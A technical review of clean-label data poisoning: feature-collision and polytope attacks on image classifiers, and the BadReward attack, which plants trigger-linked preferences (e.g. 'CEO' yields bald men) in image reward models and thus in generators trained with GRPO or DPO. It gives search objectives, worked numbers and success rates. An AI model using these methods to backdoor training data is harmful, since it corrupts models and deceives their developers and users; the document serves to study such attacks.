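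Two more recent papers use the same benchmark, but both test collisions only against frozen encoders, so neither gives a new figure for collisions against networks trained from scratch, where the earlier success rates were near zero. Both report higher success rates for gradient matching than the 45% that Schwarzschild and colleagues measured on ResNet-18. Han and colleagues report success in 75% of trials when each pixel can change by at most 8 levels and in all trials when the limit is 22, again with only 20 trials each. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to move each of 100 airplane images into each of the nine other classes and succeeded 79% of the time on average.

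Success varied widely between targets around this average. The attack always worked for 59% of the combinations of airplane and class, and it worked less than 40% of the time for 17%. Xu and colleagues ranked test images by how consistently clean networks classified them correctly during training. Among airplanes, the attack succeeded in 47% of cases for the 50 most consistent images and in 94% for the 50 least consistent. Some of the easy cases needed no poison, because the clean network already assigned the class the attacker wanted in 1,135 of the 9,000 combinations tested across all classes. The pattern still agrees with the higher success rate on outliers in *Poison Frogs*, and Xu and colleagues also found it for collisions against a frozen encoder. Shafahi and colleagues picked their outliers by the trained network's confidence, which may be too crude a guide. Xu and colleagues found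 that confidence did not predict which airplanes would resist the attack among those the network classified with near certainty.

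## Attacks on an encoder the attacker has not seen

A collision made for one encoder usually fails in another. Schwarzschild and colleagues made collision poisons with one frozen encoder and trained heads on different ones. The success rate fell from 22% to 7% on CIFAR-10 and from 49% to 2% on TinyImageNet. Some of the remaining successes may be ordinary misclassifications into the attacker's class.

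### Why the collision vanishes

Suppose the attacker uses encoder A and the developer uses encoder B. A small pixel change δ moves the base's features by about J_A δ in A and by about J_B δ in B, where J_A and J_B are the matrices of each feature's sensitivity to each pixel. The attacker chooses δ so that J_A δ closes the gap between the base and the target in A. The search doesn't require J_B δ to close the corresponding gap in B, so the poison lands somewhere else in B's feature space, often still near the base. The head then learns the base's label for a region that doesn't contain the target.

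Knowing an encoder's architecture but not its weights is not enough to make feature collisions work reliably. In *Bullseye Polytope*, Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020) reused the benchmark's CIFAR-10 poisons on a ResNet-18 that differed from the attacker's only in its weights, and the collisions succeeded in 6% of trials.

Pixel changes that make one classifier output a wrong class often work on other classifiers too. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) confirmed this, but found little or no transfer when the researchers changed a network's internal representation directly. Two networks trained to tell dogs from fish must both separate the two classes, but they can use different internal coordinates. A collision attack changes pixels to reach particular coordinates in one network, so it may not transfer to another.

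### Surrounding the target

Zhu, Huang and colleagues proposed the convex polytope attack in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*. Instead of putting one poison on top of the target, the attacker places several poisons around it, so that the target's features are a weighted average of theirs:

φ(x_t) = Σ a_j φ(x_pj), with every a_j ≥ 0 and Σ a_j = 1.

The points that can be written this way form the poisons' convex polytope. With three poisons in a plane, the polytope is the triangle with the poisons at its corners.

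Suppose a linear head with score s(x) = w·φ(x) + c gives every poison a positive score, meaning the poisons' class. Then

s(x_t) = w·Σ a_j φ(x_pj) + c = Σ a_j (w·φ(x_pj) + c) = Σ a_j s(x_pj) > 0.

The constant c can move inside the sum because the weights add up to 1. With more than two classes, the same argument applies to the difference between the poisons' class score and the score of each other class.

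For example, if three poisons have features (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4), a target at (1, 1) is their weighted average, with weights 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. A linear head with the score 1 + 0.5z₁ − 0.2z₂, where z₁ and z₂ are the two features, gives the poisons scores of 1, 3 and 0.2. It gives the target 1.3, which is the average of those scores with the same weights. Any linear head that gives all three poisons a positive score must also give the target a positive score, even though the nearest poison is 1.4 units away.

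Now suppose an unseen encoder places the target at (3, 3), outside the triangle, and leaves the poisons where they were. A head with the score 5 − z₁ − z₂ gives the poisons 5, 1 and 1 but the target −1, so the attack fails. The previous head would still give this target a positive score (1.9), so the attack can still succeed outside the triangle, but it is no longer guaranteed to. Zhu and colleagues prove that whenever the target lies outside the polytope, some linear head separates it from all the poisons.

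In practice the target will almost never lie exactly inside the polytope in an unseen encoder. Five poisons span at most four dimensions, while even a small encoder such as ResNet-18 has 512 features. What matters is how far the target lies from the polytope. The earlier bound for a single collision carries over:

s(x_t) ≥ m − ‖w‖·d,

where m is now the lowest score of any poison and d the distance from the target to the nearest point of the polytope. A single poison has to land close to the target, whereas here any point between the poisons will do.

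### Searching over several encoders

The attacker still needs some encoder to compute with. Zhu and colleagues used up to 18 substitute encoders, which an attacker trains on data similar to the developer's, and searched for poisons that surround the target in all of them. The reasoning is that a polytope that works in many encoders has a better chance of working in one more. The search minimises

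Σ_i ‖φ_i(x_t) − Σ_j a_ij φ_i(x_pj)‖² / ‖φ_i(x_t)‖²,

where i runs over the substitutes and j over the poisons. Each round finds the best weights a_ij for the current poisons, changes the pixels by one gradient step, and clips them to the perturbation budget.

The division is necessary because encoders differ in the number and size of their features. Suppose the target's features have length 100 in one encoder and length 1 in another, and the weighted average misses them by 10% of that length in both. The squared distances are 100 and 0.01, so without the division the second encoder would have almost no effect on the search. After the division, both contribute 0.01.

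Zhu and colleagues also tried ordinary collisions across all the substitutes, but these are much harder to achieve. If 18 encoders had 512 features each, every poison would have to meet 9,216 conditions, and a CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 values to adjust. In the polytope attack, five poisons meet those 9,216 conditions together, so the attacker can adjust 15,360 values and the weights. When the researchers forced collisions between pictures of hooks and a photograph of a fish, the fish's tail appeared in one hook picture and almost the whole fish in another. The polytope poisons showed almost no such traces.

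During the search, they also used dropout, which switches off random units in each substitute. Each round then uses slightly different networks, which gives some of the benefit of more substitutes without the extra memory.

### Putting the target in the middle

The distance in the polytope objective falls to zero once the target enters the polytope, so the objective does not push it further in. Aghakhani and colleagues argue that the target therefore ends up near the edge, where a small shift in another encoder puts it outside. In the triangle above, a target at (0.1, 2) is inside but only 0.1 from the left edge, while the centre, at (1.33, 1.33), is 0.94 from the nearest edge.

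Bullseye Polytope aims for the centre by giving all k poisons the same weight. It minimises

Σ_i ‖φ_i(x_t) − (1/k) Σ_j φ_i(x_pj)‖² / ‖φ_i(x_t)‖².

This differs from a collision because only the average of the poisons has to match the target, while each poison can remain far away.

To check that the gain came from centring and not just from fixing the weights in advance, the researchers tried nine sets of fixed but uneven weights. More even weights generally gave higher success rates, especially on architectures not among the substitutes. The weights found by the convex polytope search had an entropy of 1.70 bits, close to that of three equal weights, compared with 2.32 bits for equal weights on all five poisons.

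Equal weights probably also help by averaging out the poisons' errors. In an unseen encoder, each poison lands some distance from its intended position. If these errors are independent and of similar size, the error of the weighted average is proportional to √(Σ a_j²), which is smallest when all weights are equal. It is 0.45 times the error of one poison with five equal weights, and 0.65 times with weights of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0. Real errors won't be fully independent, so the advantage may be smaller.

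### Success rates and cost with frozen encoders

Both papers used the same main test on CIFAR-10. The attacker tries to make the model classify one particular frog image as a ship. The developer trains a new head on 500 images, 50 from each class, and five of the 50 ship images are poisons, or 1% of the training set. The attacker can change each pixel by up to 25.5 brightness levels, about three times the benchmark's limit. Six of the eight developer networks used architectures found among the 18 substitutes, but with different weights, and the other two used new architectures.

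In Zhu and colleagues' tests, collisions across the substitutes succeeded at most 50% of the time on every network, while the convex polytope attack's success rate was close to or above 50% on most. Aghakhani and colleagues compared the two polytope attacks after 800 rounds of search. Averaged over the eight networks, Bullseye Polytope succeeded 42.5% of the time and the convex polytope attack 37.25%. With ten poisons, the rates rose to 57.75% for Bullseye Polytope and 51.25% for the convex polytope attack.

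The two attacks differ much more in running time than in success. The convex polytope attack took 1,002 minutes on a graphics processor to complete a full search of 4,000 rounds, and it spent about 15 of those 17 hours searching for weights. Bullseye Polytope took 47 minutes. With ten poisons and 800 rounds, the convex polytope attack took 603 minutes and Bullseye Polytope took seven.

Most failures occurred because the developer's data contained real frogs close to the target. In most of these cases, the head classified some of the poisons as frogs, so the guarantee's condition did not hold. Adding more poisons helped because they could outnumber the nearby frogs. Increasing the pixel changes beyond about 13 brightness levels hardly helped.

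These rates also depend on the substitutes being trained on the same images as the developer's encoder. When the two training sets shared no images, both attacks succeeded only 20% to 25% of the time.

In Schwarzschild and colleagues' benchmark, the attacker has only one encoder and can change each pixel by up to 8 brightness levels. The table shows the benchmark's attack success rates against frozen encoders.

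| Attack | CIFAR-10, known encoder | CIFAR-10, unseen | TinyImageNet, known encoder | TinyImageNet, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 7% | 49% | 2% |
| Convex polytope | 33% | 7% | 14% | 1% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85% | 8.5% | 100% | 10.5% |

Surrounding the target thus helps a lot when the attacker knows the encoder, but does little for transfer when the attacker has only one substitute. In their own test, Aghakhani and colleagues still reached 33% with a budget of about 8 levels, using 18 substitutes. The number of substitutes is the most obvious explanation for the gap between 33% and 8.5%, but the tests also differ in other ways. The benchmark draws classes at random and pretrains the encoders on a different dataset from the one used to train the head, while the 33% result comes from frogs and ships alone.

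### When the developer also trains the encoder

If training also changes the encoder, the attacker has to allow for those changes as well as for not knowing the encoder's initial weights. A polytope built only in the last layer's features almost never worked in this setting, so Zhu and colleagues built polytopes at several depths of each substitute simultaneously. With 12 substitutes from four architectures and again five poisons, this succeeded more than 60% of the time on new networks of the same four architectures. Transferring the attack to GoogLeNet, whose design differs more from the substitutes, remained very difficult.

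Aghakhani and colleagues applied their method in the same way and limited both attacks to 1,500 rounds. The version that averages each poison's features over three random dropout patterns had an average success rate on the eight networks 26.75 percentage points higher than that of the convex polytope attack. It took 98 minutes instead of 1,180, but also failed to transfer to GoogLeNet.

These networks were fine-tuned from pretrained weights on only 500 images at a low learning rate, which makes them much easier to attack than networks trained from scratch.

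The benchmark had shown that ordinary collisions rarely work after the target image is changed, even if it is only mirrored. The researchers also addressed this weakness, by centring the poisons on the average features of several photographs of the same car, taken from different angles. Using five photographs instead of one raised the success rate on new angles by more than 16 points for frozen encoders and by 12 points for retrained ones, with the same number of poisons.

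### Public encoders such as CLIP

An attacker who knows that the developer uses a particular frozen public encoder, such as CLIP, does not need these substitutes. Duan and colleagues assume such an attacker for the clean-label version of BadReward. In the benchmark, knowing the encoder raised Bullseye Polytope's success rate roughly tenfold.

The attacker may still not know which public encoder the developer chose, because many variants of CLIP now exist. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, tested how well pixel changes transfer between them. They searched for a single pattern that shifts the features of any picture it is added to. A pattern found with one substitute encoder removed 48.4% of the accuracy of nine unseen CLIP-type encoders, averaged over eight image collections. With 16, 32 and 64 substitutes, the figure rose to 69.2%, 73.6% and 75.6%. On ImageNet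 alone, it rose from 31.2% with one substitute to 63.4% with 64.

The attack could use more substitutes without a proportional increase in computation, because each step used only a few encoders, mainly those that the current pattern affected least. With a pool of 16, choosing one per step worked about as well as using all 16. The choice of substitutes also mattered, since patterns made on transformer encoders transferred to convolutional ones, but the reverse worked poorly.

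These rates do not measure poisoning success, because the pattern only has to move features away from their original place, in any direction, while a poison has to bring them close to one particular target. The budget of 12 brightness levels also exceeds the benchmark's. A targeted version in the same paper is closer to poisoning, because it pulls a picture's features towards those of a chosen text. In examples from the paper, models that describe images then produced text matching the attacker's choice.

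The results suggest that modern CLIP encoders share enough weaknesses for a large pool of substitutes to be useful. A large pool of public encoders may also include the developer's own, and the attacker would then be searching on the right encoder without knowing it.

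## Poisoning an image reward model without changing labels

BadReward targets a whole kind of picture, whereas the attacks on classifiers tried to get one chosen picture misclassified. The attacker wants the reward model to favour pictures containing a target concept that nobody asked for whenever the prompt contains a trigger word. For example, with the trigger "CEO" and the concept "bald", the poisoned reward model should score a picture of a bald CEO above an equally good picture of a CEO with hair.

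Duan and colleagues describe two versions of the attack. In the label-controlled version, the attacker submits pairs in which one image openly shows the concept, and also labels that image as preferred. In the clean-label version, the attacker supplies the images and honest annotators choose between them. Only the clean-label version needs feature collisions. In both versions, the attacker influences the reward model only through its training data.

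### Three images and a collision

For each poisoned pair, the attacker takes a prompt containing the trigger and prepares three images. The base fits the prompt, looks good and does not show the concept. The target shows the concept. The inferior image is a visibly worse answer to the prompt than the base. In the 2025 version of their paper, Duan and colleagues generated the inferior images with fewer refinement steps to make them easier for annotators to reject.

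The attacker then alters the base until its features lie close to the target's:

x_p = the x that minimises ‖φ(x) − φ(x_t)‖², with no pixel further than ε from x_b.

This is the collision search from *Poison Frogs* with a hard limit on how much each pixel can change, instead of a penalty. A common CLIP encoder turns 150,528 pixel values into 768 features, so the search can adjust about 196 values per feature. That is more than it had with InceptionV3, where it always succeeded.

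The annotator never sees the target. The choice is between the collided image, which still looks like the base, and the inferior image. An honest annotator picks the collided image because it is the better picture, and that is the label the attacker wants. But the reward model's head receives only features, so it learns from a comparison between something close to the target and the inferior image:

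L ≈ −log σ(r(target) − r(inferior)).

The recorded preference is accurate for the pictures shown to the annotator, but the encoder turns it into a preference for a picture the annotator never saw.

### A worked example with two features

Suppose the encoder has two features, one for quality and one for the concept. The base has features (1, 0), and the collision changes them to (1, 0.9). The inferior image has features (0.2, 0). The head starts with weights w = (1, 0), so its reward depends only on quality.

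The collided image scores 1 and the inferior one 0.2, a margin of 0.8, so the model gives the annotator's choice a probability of 69%. The two images' features differ by (0.8, 0.9). With a step size of 1, training multiplies this difference by the remaining 31% and adds the result, about (0.25, 0.28), to the weights, which become (1.25, 0.28).

The update changes how the model compares two new images of equal quality, one with the concept (a concept feature of 1) and one without it. Before the update, the model gave each a 50% chance of winning. Afterwards, the image with the concept wins with probability σ(0.28), or 57%. Repeating the step ten times on the same training pair raises the probability to about 77%.

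Without the collision, the preferred image would have kept its features of (1, 0). The update would then have been (0.25, 0), and the weight on the concept would have stayed at zero, so the annotator's choice alone does no harm here.

Starting with a negative weight on the concept offers little protection, as the same arithmetic shows. Suppose the weights start at (1, −1), as they might if the concept is blood. The collided image then scores 0.1 and the inferior image 0.2, so the annotator's choice contradicts the model's ranking. The remaining error is about 52% instead of 31%, and the first step therefore raises the concept's weight by 0.47 instead of 0.28. By the fourth step on this pair, the weight is positive.

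A collision that gets only halfway still has some effect. If the collided image had features (1, 0.45), the first step would raise the concept's weight by 0.14. In the attack on a single fish, the target either crossed the decision boundary or did not, so a poison that landed too far away could achieve nothing. A reward has no such boundary, so the effects of many weak poisons can add up. The attacker also uses a different target for each poison, so the peculiarities of individual targets tend to cancel over hundreds of pairs, leaving the concept they share.

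Clean training data also counteracts the poison less in a reward model than in a classifier, where real fish images near the target counteract it. In a reward model, the clean data would need to include comparisons for similar prompts in which annotators rejected images because they showed the concept. Such comparisons are rare because annotators seldom have a reason to reject, for example, an image of a CEO for showing a bald person.

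### Tying the preference to a trigger

The two-feature model would favour the concept for every prompt, and an attacker who wants a trigger needs more than this. Simply adding features of the prompt to the list is not enough. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of image features and prompt features:

r = u·φ(image) + v·φ(prompt).

Both images in a pair share the same prompt, so the second term cancels when the model compares them. The model's preference between two given images therefore doesn't depend on the prompt.

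The model must therefore have features that combine prompt and image. Suppose a third feature equals the concept feature when the prompt contains the trigger and 0 otherwise. The poisoned pair now differs by (0.8, 0.9, 0.9), and the first step gives both the concept and the third feature a weight of 0.28. For prompts with the trigger, the two weights add up, and an image with the concept beats its twin with probability 64%. For other prompts, the probability is 57%, so part of the preference also applies without the trigger.

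Clean data can correct this leak. If annotators are indifferent to the concept when the trigger is absent, training on their choices moves the concept's general weight back towards zero but does not change the weight on the product of concept and trigger. Training on the poisoned pairs then shifts more of the preference onto that product. The clean data therefore make the attack more selective and harder to notice.

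Both reward models that Duan and colleagues attacked can form such combinations. One, which they call CLIP-RM, follows a design from *Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback* (2023), in which a small network computes a score from CLIP's embeddings of the image and the prompt. The 2023 paper trained its network on images that people had marked as good or bad. In the 2025 version of BadReward, the network took 768 numbers for the image and 768 for the prompt and passed them through three hidden layers. These layers are nonlinear, so they can learn to respond to a concept only when the prompt contains a certain word. The other model, ImageReward, builds on BLIP, in which the part that processes the text also takes in the image.

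### The reward experiments

Duan and colleagues started from 44,900 clean preference triplets, each with a prompt, a preferred image and a rejected image. They froze the encoders of both reward models. Poisoned pairs made up 2% of the data, and each pixel in a collided image differed from the base image by at most 8/255. They generated the attacker's images with Flux.1 and Z-Image-Turbo.

They chose six combinations of trigger and concept:

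- "accident" and blood
- "attractive" and black skin
- "CEO" and bald
- "fruit" and strawberry
- "cat" and anime style
- "old" and eyeglasses

Two measures of what the reward model has learned compare its rewards for images with and without the concept, using prompts that contain the trigger. The reward offset degree is the average difference between these rewards after a sigmoid maps each one to between 0 and 1. The reward control rate is the share of comparisons in which the image with the concept gets the higher reward. If the concept has no effect on the reward, the offset is near 0 and the control rate is near 0.5.

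The control rate measures how often the image with the concept wins, and the offset measures by how much. If that image wins every comparison by 0.02, the control rate is 1 but the offset is only 0.02. The size of the offset matters because outputs also differ in quality. In the worked example, the concept makes up for a quality deficit of about 0.22 units after one step and 0.59 after ten.

For most goals, the clean CLIP-RM and ImageReward models showed almost no preference either way. After poisoning, the offset rose sharply for both models, and the control rate approached or reached 1.0 in almost all cases.

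Blood in accident scenes was the exception, because the clean models usually gave higher rewards to images without it. CLIP-RM gave the bloody image the higher reward in only 25.8% of comparisons before poisoning and in 97.6% after. ImageReward's control rate also rose, from well below 0.5 to above 0.80. Duan and colleagues attribute the low initial rates to "safety-aligned backbones", but the clean preference data seem a more likely source, at least for CLIP-RM. CLIP was trained to match pictures with captions, which is no reason to expect low scores for blood, whereas people who compare pictures may well prefer the less gruesome one.

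The offset was smaller for anime-style cats and old people with glasses than for the other four goals. Duan and colleagues suspect a mismatch between generators. The poisons came from Flux.1 and Z-Image, but the reward models were meant to judge images from SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3.5. If anime cats from different generators have somewhat different features, a preference learned from one generator's cats will only partly carry over to another's. This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. The attacker plants a preference for a region of feature space, so the attack depends on the victim's generator producing images in that region. When the researchers then trained the generators, the attack for anime-style cats succeeded on SDXL but failed on Stable Diffusion 3.5.

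### The amount of poison and the size of the change

Relative to 44,900 clean triplets, 2% is roughly 900 poisoned pairs. A single image was enough against a frozen InceptionV3, but here the attacker also wants the preference to carry over to images the model has never seen.

The 2% figure also understates how concentrated the poison is, so a developer who looks only at the overall share of suspicious data could underestimate the attack. All of the poisoned prompts for one goal contain the trigger, and most clean prompts do not. If 50 of the clean prompts mentioned a CEO, poisoned pairs would outnumber clean ones by 18 to 1 among prompts that mention one. The ratio would be lower for a common word such as "old", which appears in more clean prompts.

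Duan and colleagues settled on 2% and 8/255 after trying other values, but they varied the poison share only in the label-controlled version, where the preferred image is the target itself. The clean-label version uses a collided image, whose features are only close to the target's, so each pair should teach the model less, and a given effect may require a larger share of poison. In the 2025 version of the paper, which measured the effect on older image generators rather than on the reward, raising the share from 1% to 3% generally strengthened the effect, but some runs with 1% did better than runs with 2% or 3%.

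A larger ε lets the search bring the features closer to the target's but makes the change easier to see. At 8/255, collided images had an average SSIM of about 0.90 with their bases. SSIM measures shared visual structure and reaches 1 for identical pictures. The signal-to-noise ratio was 35.4 decibels for images from Z-Image-Turbo and 36.0 for those from Flux.1. Both ratios correspond to a typical change of about four brightness levels per pixel, half the maximum allowed.

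A third measure, LPIPS, gave distances of 0.22 and 0.23, where 0 means no difference. These results are less reassuring than those from the other two measures. However, LPIPS compares images using a neural network's features, and the attack is designed to change a network's features while preserving the image's appearance. Some of the measured distance may therefore be invisible to people, so human judges are needed to determine whether the images look normal.

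### The annotator study

Duan and colleagues ran a blind study with 120 pairs of images for each version of the attack, 20 for each goal. Each pair contained the inferior image and either the collided image, in the clean-label version, or the undisguised target, in the label-controlled version. Three annotators judged every pair independently. They chose the better image in the first task and flagged images that looked anomalous in the second.

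| Result | Collided image | Undisguised target |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred to the inferior image, combined verdict | 91.67% | 70.83% |
| Preferred, range across the three annotators | 78.33% to 89.17% | 49.17% to 70.00% |
| Flagged as anomalous, combined verdict | 0.83% | 0.00% |
| Flagged, range across the three annotators | 0.83% to 7.50% | 0.00% to 5.00% |

The combined verdict favoured the collided image in 110 of 120 pairs and flagged one. This supports the central claim that honest annotators will supply the label. The researchers call the study small and its evidence limited. With 120 pairs, sampling error alone leaves a range of about 85% to 95% for the true preference rate, and three annotators are too few to represent a large crowd of paid workers.

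The combined figure for preferences is higher than the figure for any individual annotator, so it can't be an average. A majority vote would produce this pattern, since two annotators can outvote a third who makes a mistake. In a dataset with only one judgement per pair, the share of correctly labelled poisons would be closer to the individual rates, which go as low as 78%.

Annotators' wrong choices limit how strong a preference the attacker can plant. In the two-feature example, training on unanimous choices keeps raising the concept's weight, though at a slowing rate. If annotators choose the collided image only 91.67% of the time, the weight stops rising once the model predicts that share, and the model then prefers an image with the concept over an otherwise identical one without it with probability 73%. At 78.33%, that probability is 57%. These numbers depend on the invented features,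 but more wrong choices generally weaken the planted preference. An attacker therefore benefits when the inferior images are clearly bad, and careless annotators make a dataset harder to poison in this way.

The attacker may not need the collision. Annotators preferred the undisguised target image in 70.83% of pairs, although it contained something the prompt had not asked for, and the combined verdict flagged none of these images. This is unsurprising for several goals, because a strawberry is a fruit and many old people wear glasses, so the target is a good answer to the prompt. An attacker could submit such images unaltered and leave the labels to honest annotators. The collision raises the preference rate by about 21 percentage points. It also hides patterns, such as all the CEOs being bald, from anyone who looks through the preferred images.

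The undisguised targets contained no hidden changes, so they serve as a baseline for the flagging task. Individual annotators flagged up to 5% of them and up to 7.5% of the collided images. That difference, three images out of 120, is too small to suggest that annotators could see the alterations, though it doesn't rule this out.

### Who could submit the pairs

The clean-label attack requires someone to supply both images in a pair shown to annotators. The paper assumes that a contributor to a crowdsourcing project could do this. That assumption is unverified, and the way the clean data were collected gives some reason to doubt it. The data came from Rapidata, a company that gathers human judgements. *Finding the subjective truth* describes Rapidata's benchmark for image generators. The company chooses the 282 prompts, generates four images per prompt with each model, and shows them to annotators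 against the other models' images, so an annotator in such a project cannot add images.

Rapidata obtained images through the providers' own interfaces where it could, so a malicious provider could return collided images when it recognises a trigger in a prompt. This route is speculative and weaker than the one in the paper. The provider would control only one image in each comparison, and the competitor's image might well be better. The provider would also not choose the prompts, and the 282 prompts may contain few triggers.

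Projects that collect preferences from their own users or merge datasets from several sources would be more exposed. Someone who publishes a preference dataset can include false labels, so clean labels are useful to an attacker mainly because they would pass a later check in which new annotators judge a sample of the pairs again. In all of these cases, the collision must also survive any resizing or compression before the image reaches the encoder.

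### Encoders that training changes

The clean-label attack assumes that the attacker knows the reward model's encoder exactly and that the encoder stays frozen. Both assumptions are reasonable for CLIP-RM but fit ImageReward less well than the experiments suggest. The original *ImageReward* (2023) trained on 136,892 comparisons and got the best accuracy when it froze 70% of BLIP's transformer layers and trained the rest. BadReward's frozen variant is therefore easier to attack than the model ImageReward's developers recommended.

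The attack could still work when only some layers are frozen. The frozen layers come first, so if two images produce the same output at the last frozen layer, they will also produce the same output at every later layer, however training changes those layers. The attacker could aim for a collision at the last frozen layer, but this would require matching many numbers. In a vision transformer of the size that ImageReward uses, an intermediate layer typically describes each of 196 image patches with 1,024 numbers. That makes about 200,000 numbers to match, more than the 150,528 pixel values available. The search by Sabour and colleagues also worked much less well at a layer with more outputs than inputs. Alternatively, the attacker could aim for a collision at the final layer and hope that a low learning rate changes the features only a little.

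More recent reward models vary widely. *DiT-Reward* (2026) takes its features from an image generator instead of CLIP or BLIP. It predicted human preferences with 57.5% to 78.0% accuracy on four test sets when the 8.1-billion-parameter Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large served as a frozen encoder and only the head was trained. A frozen encoder can therefore still work, and this one is publicly available. It is also far larger than CLIP, and an attack that was easy on one kind of encoder may not be easy on another.

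*AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) compares some of the reward models available to developers. They include ImageReward and three other scorers from the CLIP generation, as well as the newer HPSv3 and UnifiedReward, which developers built by fine-tuning vision-language models, large models that process images and text together. The classifier experiments showed that fine-tuning can undo a collision. BadReward's results on reward models cover only frozen encoders, so they don't show whether the attack would work on the newer models.

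### When an AI system is the judge

*AutoRubric-T2I* also tests vision-language models that judge images without training on preferences, including Google's Gemini 3 Flash. A developer who uses such a judge directly as the reward has no preference data for an attacker to poison. Other developers may use an AI judge to label image pairs and then train a reward model on those labels. Duan and colleagues tested only human annotators, and it is unclear whether an AI judge would supply the same labels.

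If the judge's encoder differs from the reward model's, the judge would probably rate the collided image above the inferior one, as people would, because collisions transfer poorly between encoders. The attacker would then get the intended label. The judge would also label many pairs cheaply, without a person who might occasionally notice something odd.

If the judge's encoder is the same or closely related, the judge may detect the target instead. If the target is blood, the judge might reject the image because the prompt did not mention blood, even though no person can see any. If the target is strawberries or glasses, it might accept the image anyway, as the human annotators often did with the undisguised targets. The clean reward model in the paper is roughly this kind of judge, and its scores exposed only a small share of the poisons.

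AI judges also differ from people on images that nobody has tampered with. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) compares two ways to improve an image generator: reinforcement learning and using a vision-language model to pick the best of 16 images. On prompts that specify the positions of objects, people found reinforcement learning ahead by 37 and 39 percentage points in two checks. The lead was only 6.3 and 10.1 points with the paper's own AI judge, and 16.5 points both times with a second judge from another developer that uses a different language model.

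The AI judges underestimated the gap because they passed many wrong images that another AI model had picked, and a larger judge had the same weakness. A model picking images seems to favour those with errors that models overlook. Judges from different model families made the same kind of mistake, which suggests that a second AI judge is a weaker safeguard than a human one. No one altered pixels in this study, so it does not measure how well feature collisions would work.

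## What the poisoned reward does to the image generator

Duan and colleagues also measured how the poison changes the images that users would see. They trained two openly available image generators, SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium (SD 3.5), each with two methods. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) uses the poisoned reward model to score images the generator makes during training. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the generator directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. In 21 of the 24 combinations of goal, generator and method, the trained generator drew the attacker's concept in more than half of its images for prompts containing the trigger.

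### GRPO and the generator's own images

In GRPO, the generator makes a group of images for each prompt, and the reward model scores them. Each image then gets an advantage, which compares its reward with the rest of the group:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Training makes images with a positive advantage more likely and images with a negative one less likely. The generator then makes a new group of images, and the same reward model scores them.

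The groups in the BadReward experiments had four images each. Suppose the prompt mentions a CEO and one image shows a bald man. The images are equally good, but the poisoned reward model gives the image of the bald man 1.02 and the others 1.00. The mean is 1.005 and the standard deviation about 0.0087, so that image's advantage is +1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58. A reward gap of 0.2 would produce the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale.

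Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) call this effect an "illusory advantage" in *Pref-GRPO* and show that the update grows as the standard deviation shrinks. Training can also go wrong without an attacker. When they trained generators with ordinary reward models, one led to oversaturated colours and another to unnaturally dark images, while the rewards kept rising.

Real images also differ in quality, which partly hides the planted preference. Suppose the four images would earn 0.7, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.3 for quality, and the concept adds 0.1 to whichever image contains it. That image's advantage is then −1.17, −0.12, 0.73 or 1.45, depending on its quality. If each case is equally likely, the average is +0.22, compared with zero without the planted preference. A single group may well push the generator away from the concept, but over many groups the quality differences cancel and leave a consistent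 push toward it. As the generator draws the concept more often, more groups contain it, and the reward model has more chances to reinforce it.

GRPO also penalises drift from the starting generator. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which developed the version that Duan and colleagues used, tested this penalty on SD 3.5 with a reward for placing and counting objects correctly. Accuracy rose from 63% to 95% with or without the penalty. A measure of image quality fell from 4.07 to 2.77 without it but only to 4.01 with it. The penalty protected general quality without stopping the generator from learning what the reward favoured, although training took longer. The generator would probably learn a planted preference despite the penalty too.

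Wang and colleagues' remedy is to compare every pair of images in the group and use each image's share of wins as its reward. This may reduce the effect of trivial score differences, but if the reward model was trained on poisoned pairs, the image with the concept could still win most comparisons. Their experiments cover ordinary flaws in reward models, so they don't show how well the method would work against poisoning.

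### DPO and the pairs themselves

DPO uses the generator's own probabilities as a reward. For an image x and a prompt p,

r(x, p) = β log( π(x|p) / π_ref(x|p) ),

where π is the probability that the generator in training produces the image, π_ref is the same probability for the starting generator, and β is a constant. An image's reward therefore rises when training makes the image more likely than it was at the start. Putting this reward into the Bradley-Terry loss gives

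L = −log σ( r(preferred) − r(rejected) ).

At the start, both rewards are zero and the loss is 0.69. If β is 1 and training makes the preferred image twice as likely and the rejected image half as likely, the difference between the rewards is log 4, or about 1.39, and the loss falls to 0.22. These probabilities are hard to compute for an image generator, so Diffusion-DPO, the version used in the experiments, instead measures how well the generator removes noise from each image.

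The generator makes no new images for scoring during this training, so no feedback loop amplifies a small preference. The attack's whole effect must come from the poisoned pairs. However, the attack does not depend on the generator happening to draw the concept first.

### How often the concept appeared

The concept appearance rate is the share of images that show the concept when the prompt contains the trigger but does not ask for the concept. Three vision-language models checked each image, and Duan and colleagues counted the concept as present if at least two detected it. The test prompts came from different language models than those that wrote the poisoned prompts.

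| Trigger and concept | SDXL, clean | SDXL, DPO | SDXL, GRPO | SD 3.5, clean | SD 3.5, DPO | SD 3.5, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident, blood | 3.13% | 51.56% | 60.94% | 4.69% | 40.63% | 92.58% |
| Attractive, black skin | 2.34% | 87.50% | 52.38% | 1.56% | 87.50% | 67.58% |
| CEO, bald | 4.76% | 53.91% | 62.50% | 9.38% | 92.19% | 64.84% |
| Fruit, strawberry | 9.38% | 78.91% | 85.94% | 6.25% | 96.88% | 89.84% |
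| Cat, anime style | 3.91% | 82.81% | 53.13% | 0.00% | 15.62% | 1.95% |
| Old, eyeglasses | 26.56% | 96.88% | 84.38% | 7.81% | 92.19% | 87.50% |

The highest rate, 96.88%, occurred twice, both times with DPO. DPO did better than GRPO in eight of the 12 generator-goal pairs, so the attack doesn't need the feedback loop. GRPO did better on blood with both generators, by 52 percentage points on SD 3.5. Some of the images without the concept were ambiguous. For example, the judges can't tell whether an old man wears glasses if he stands far away or has his back to the viewer.

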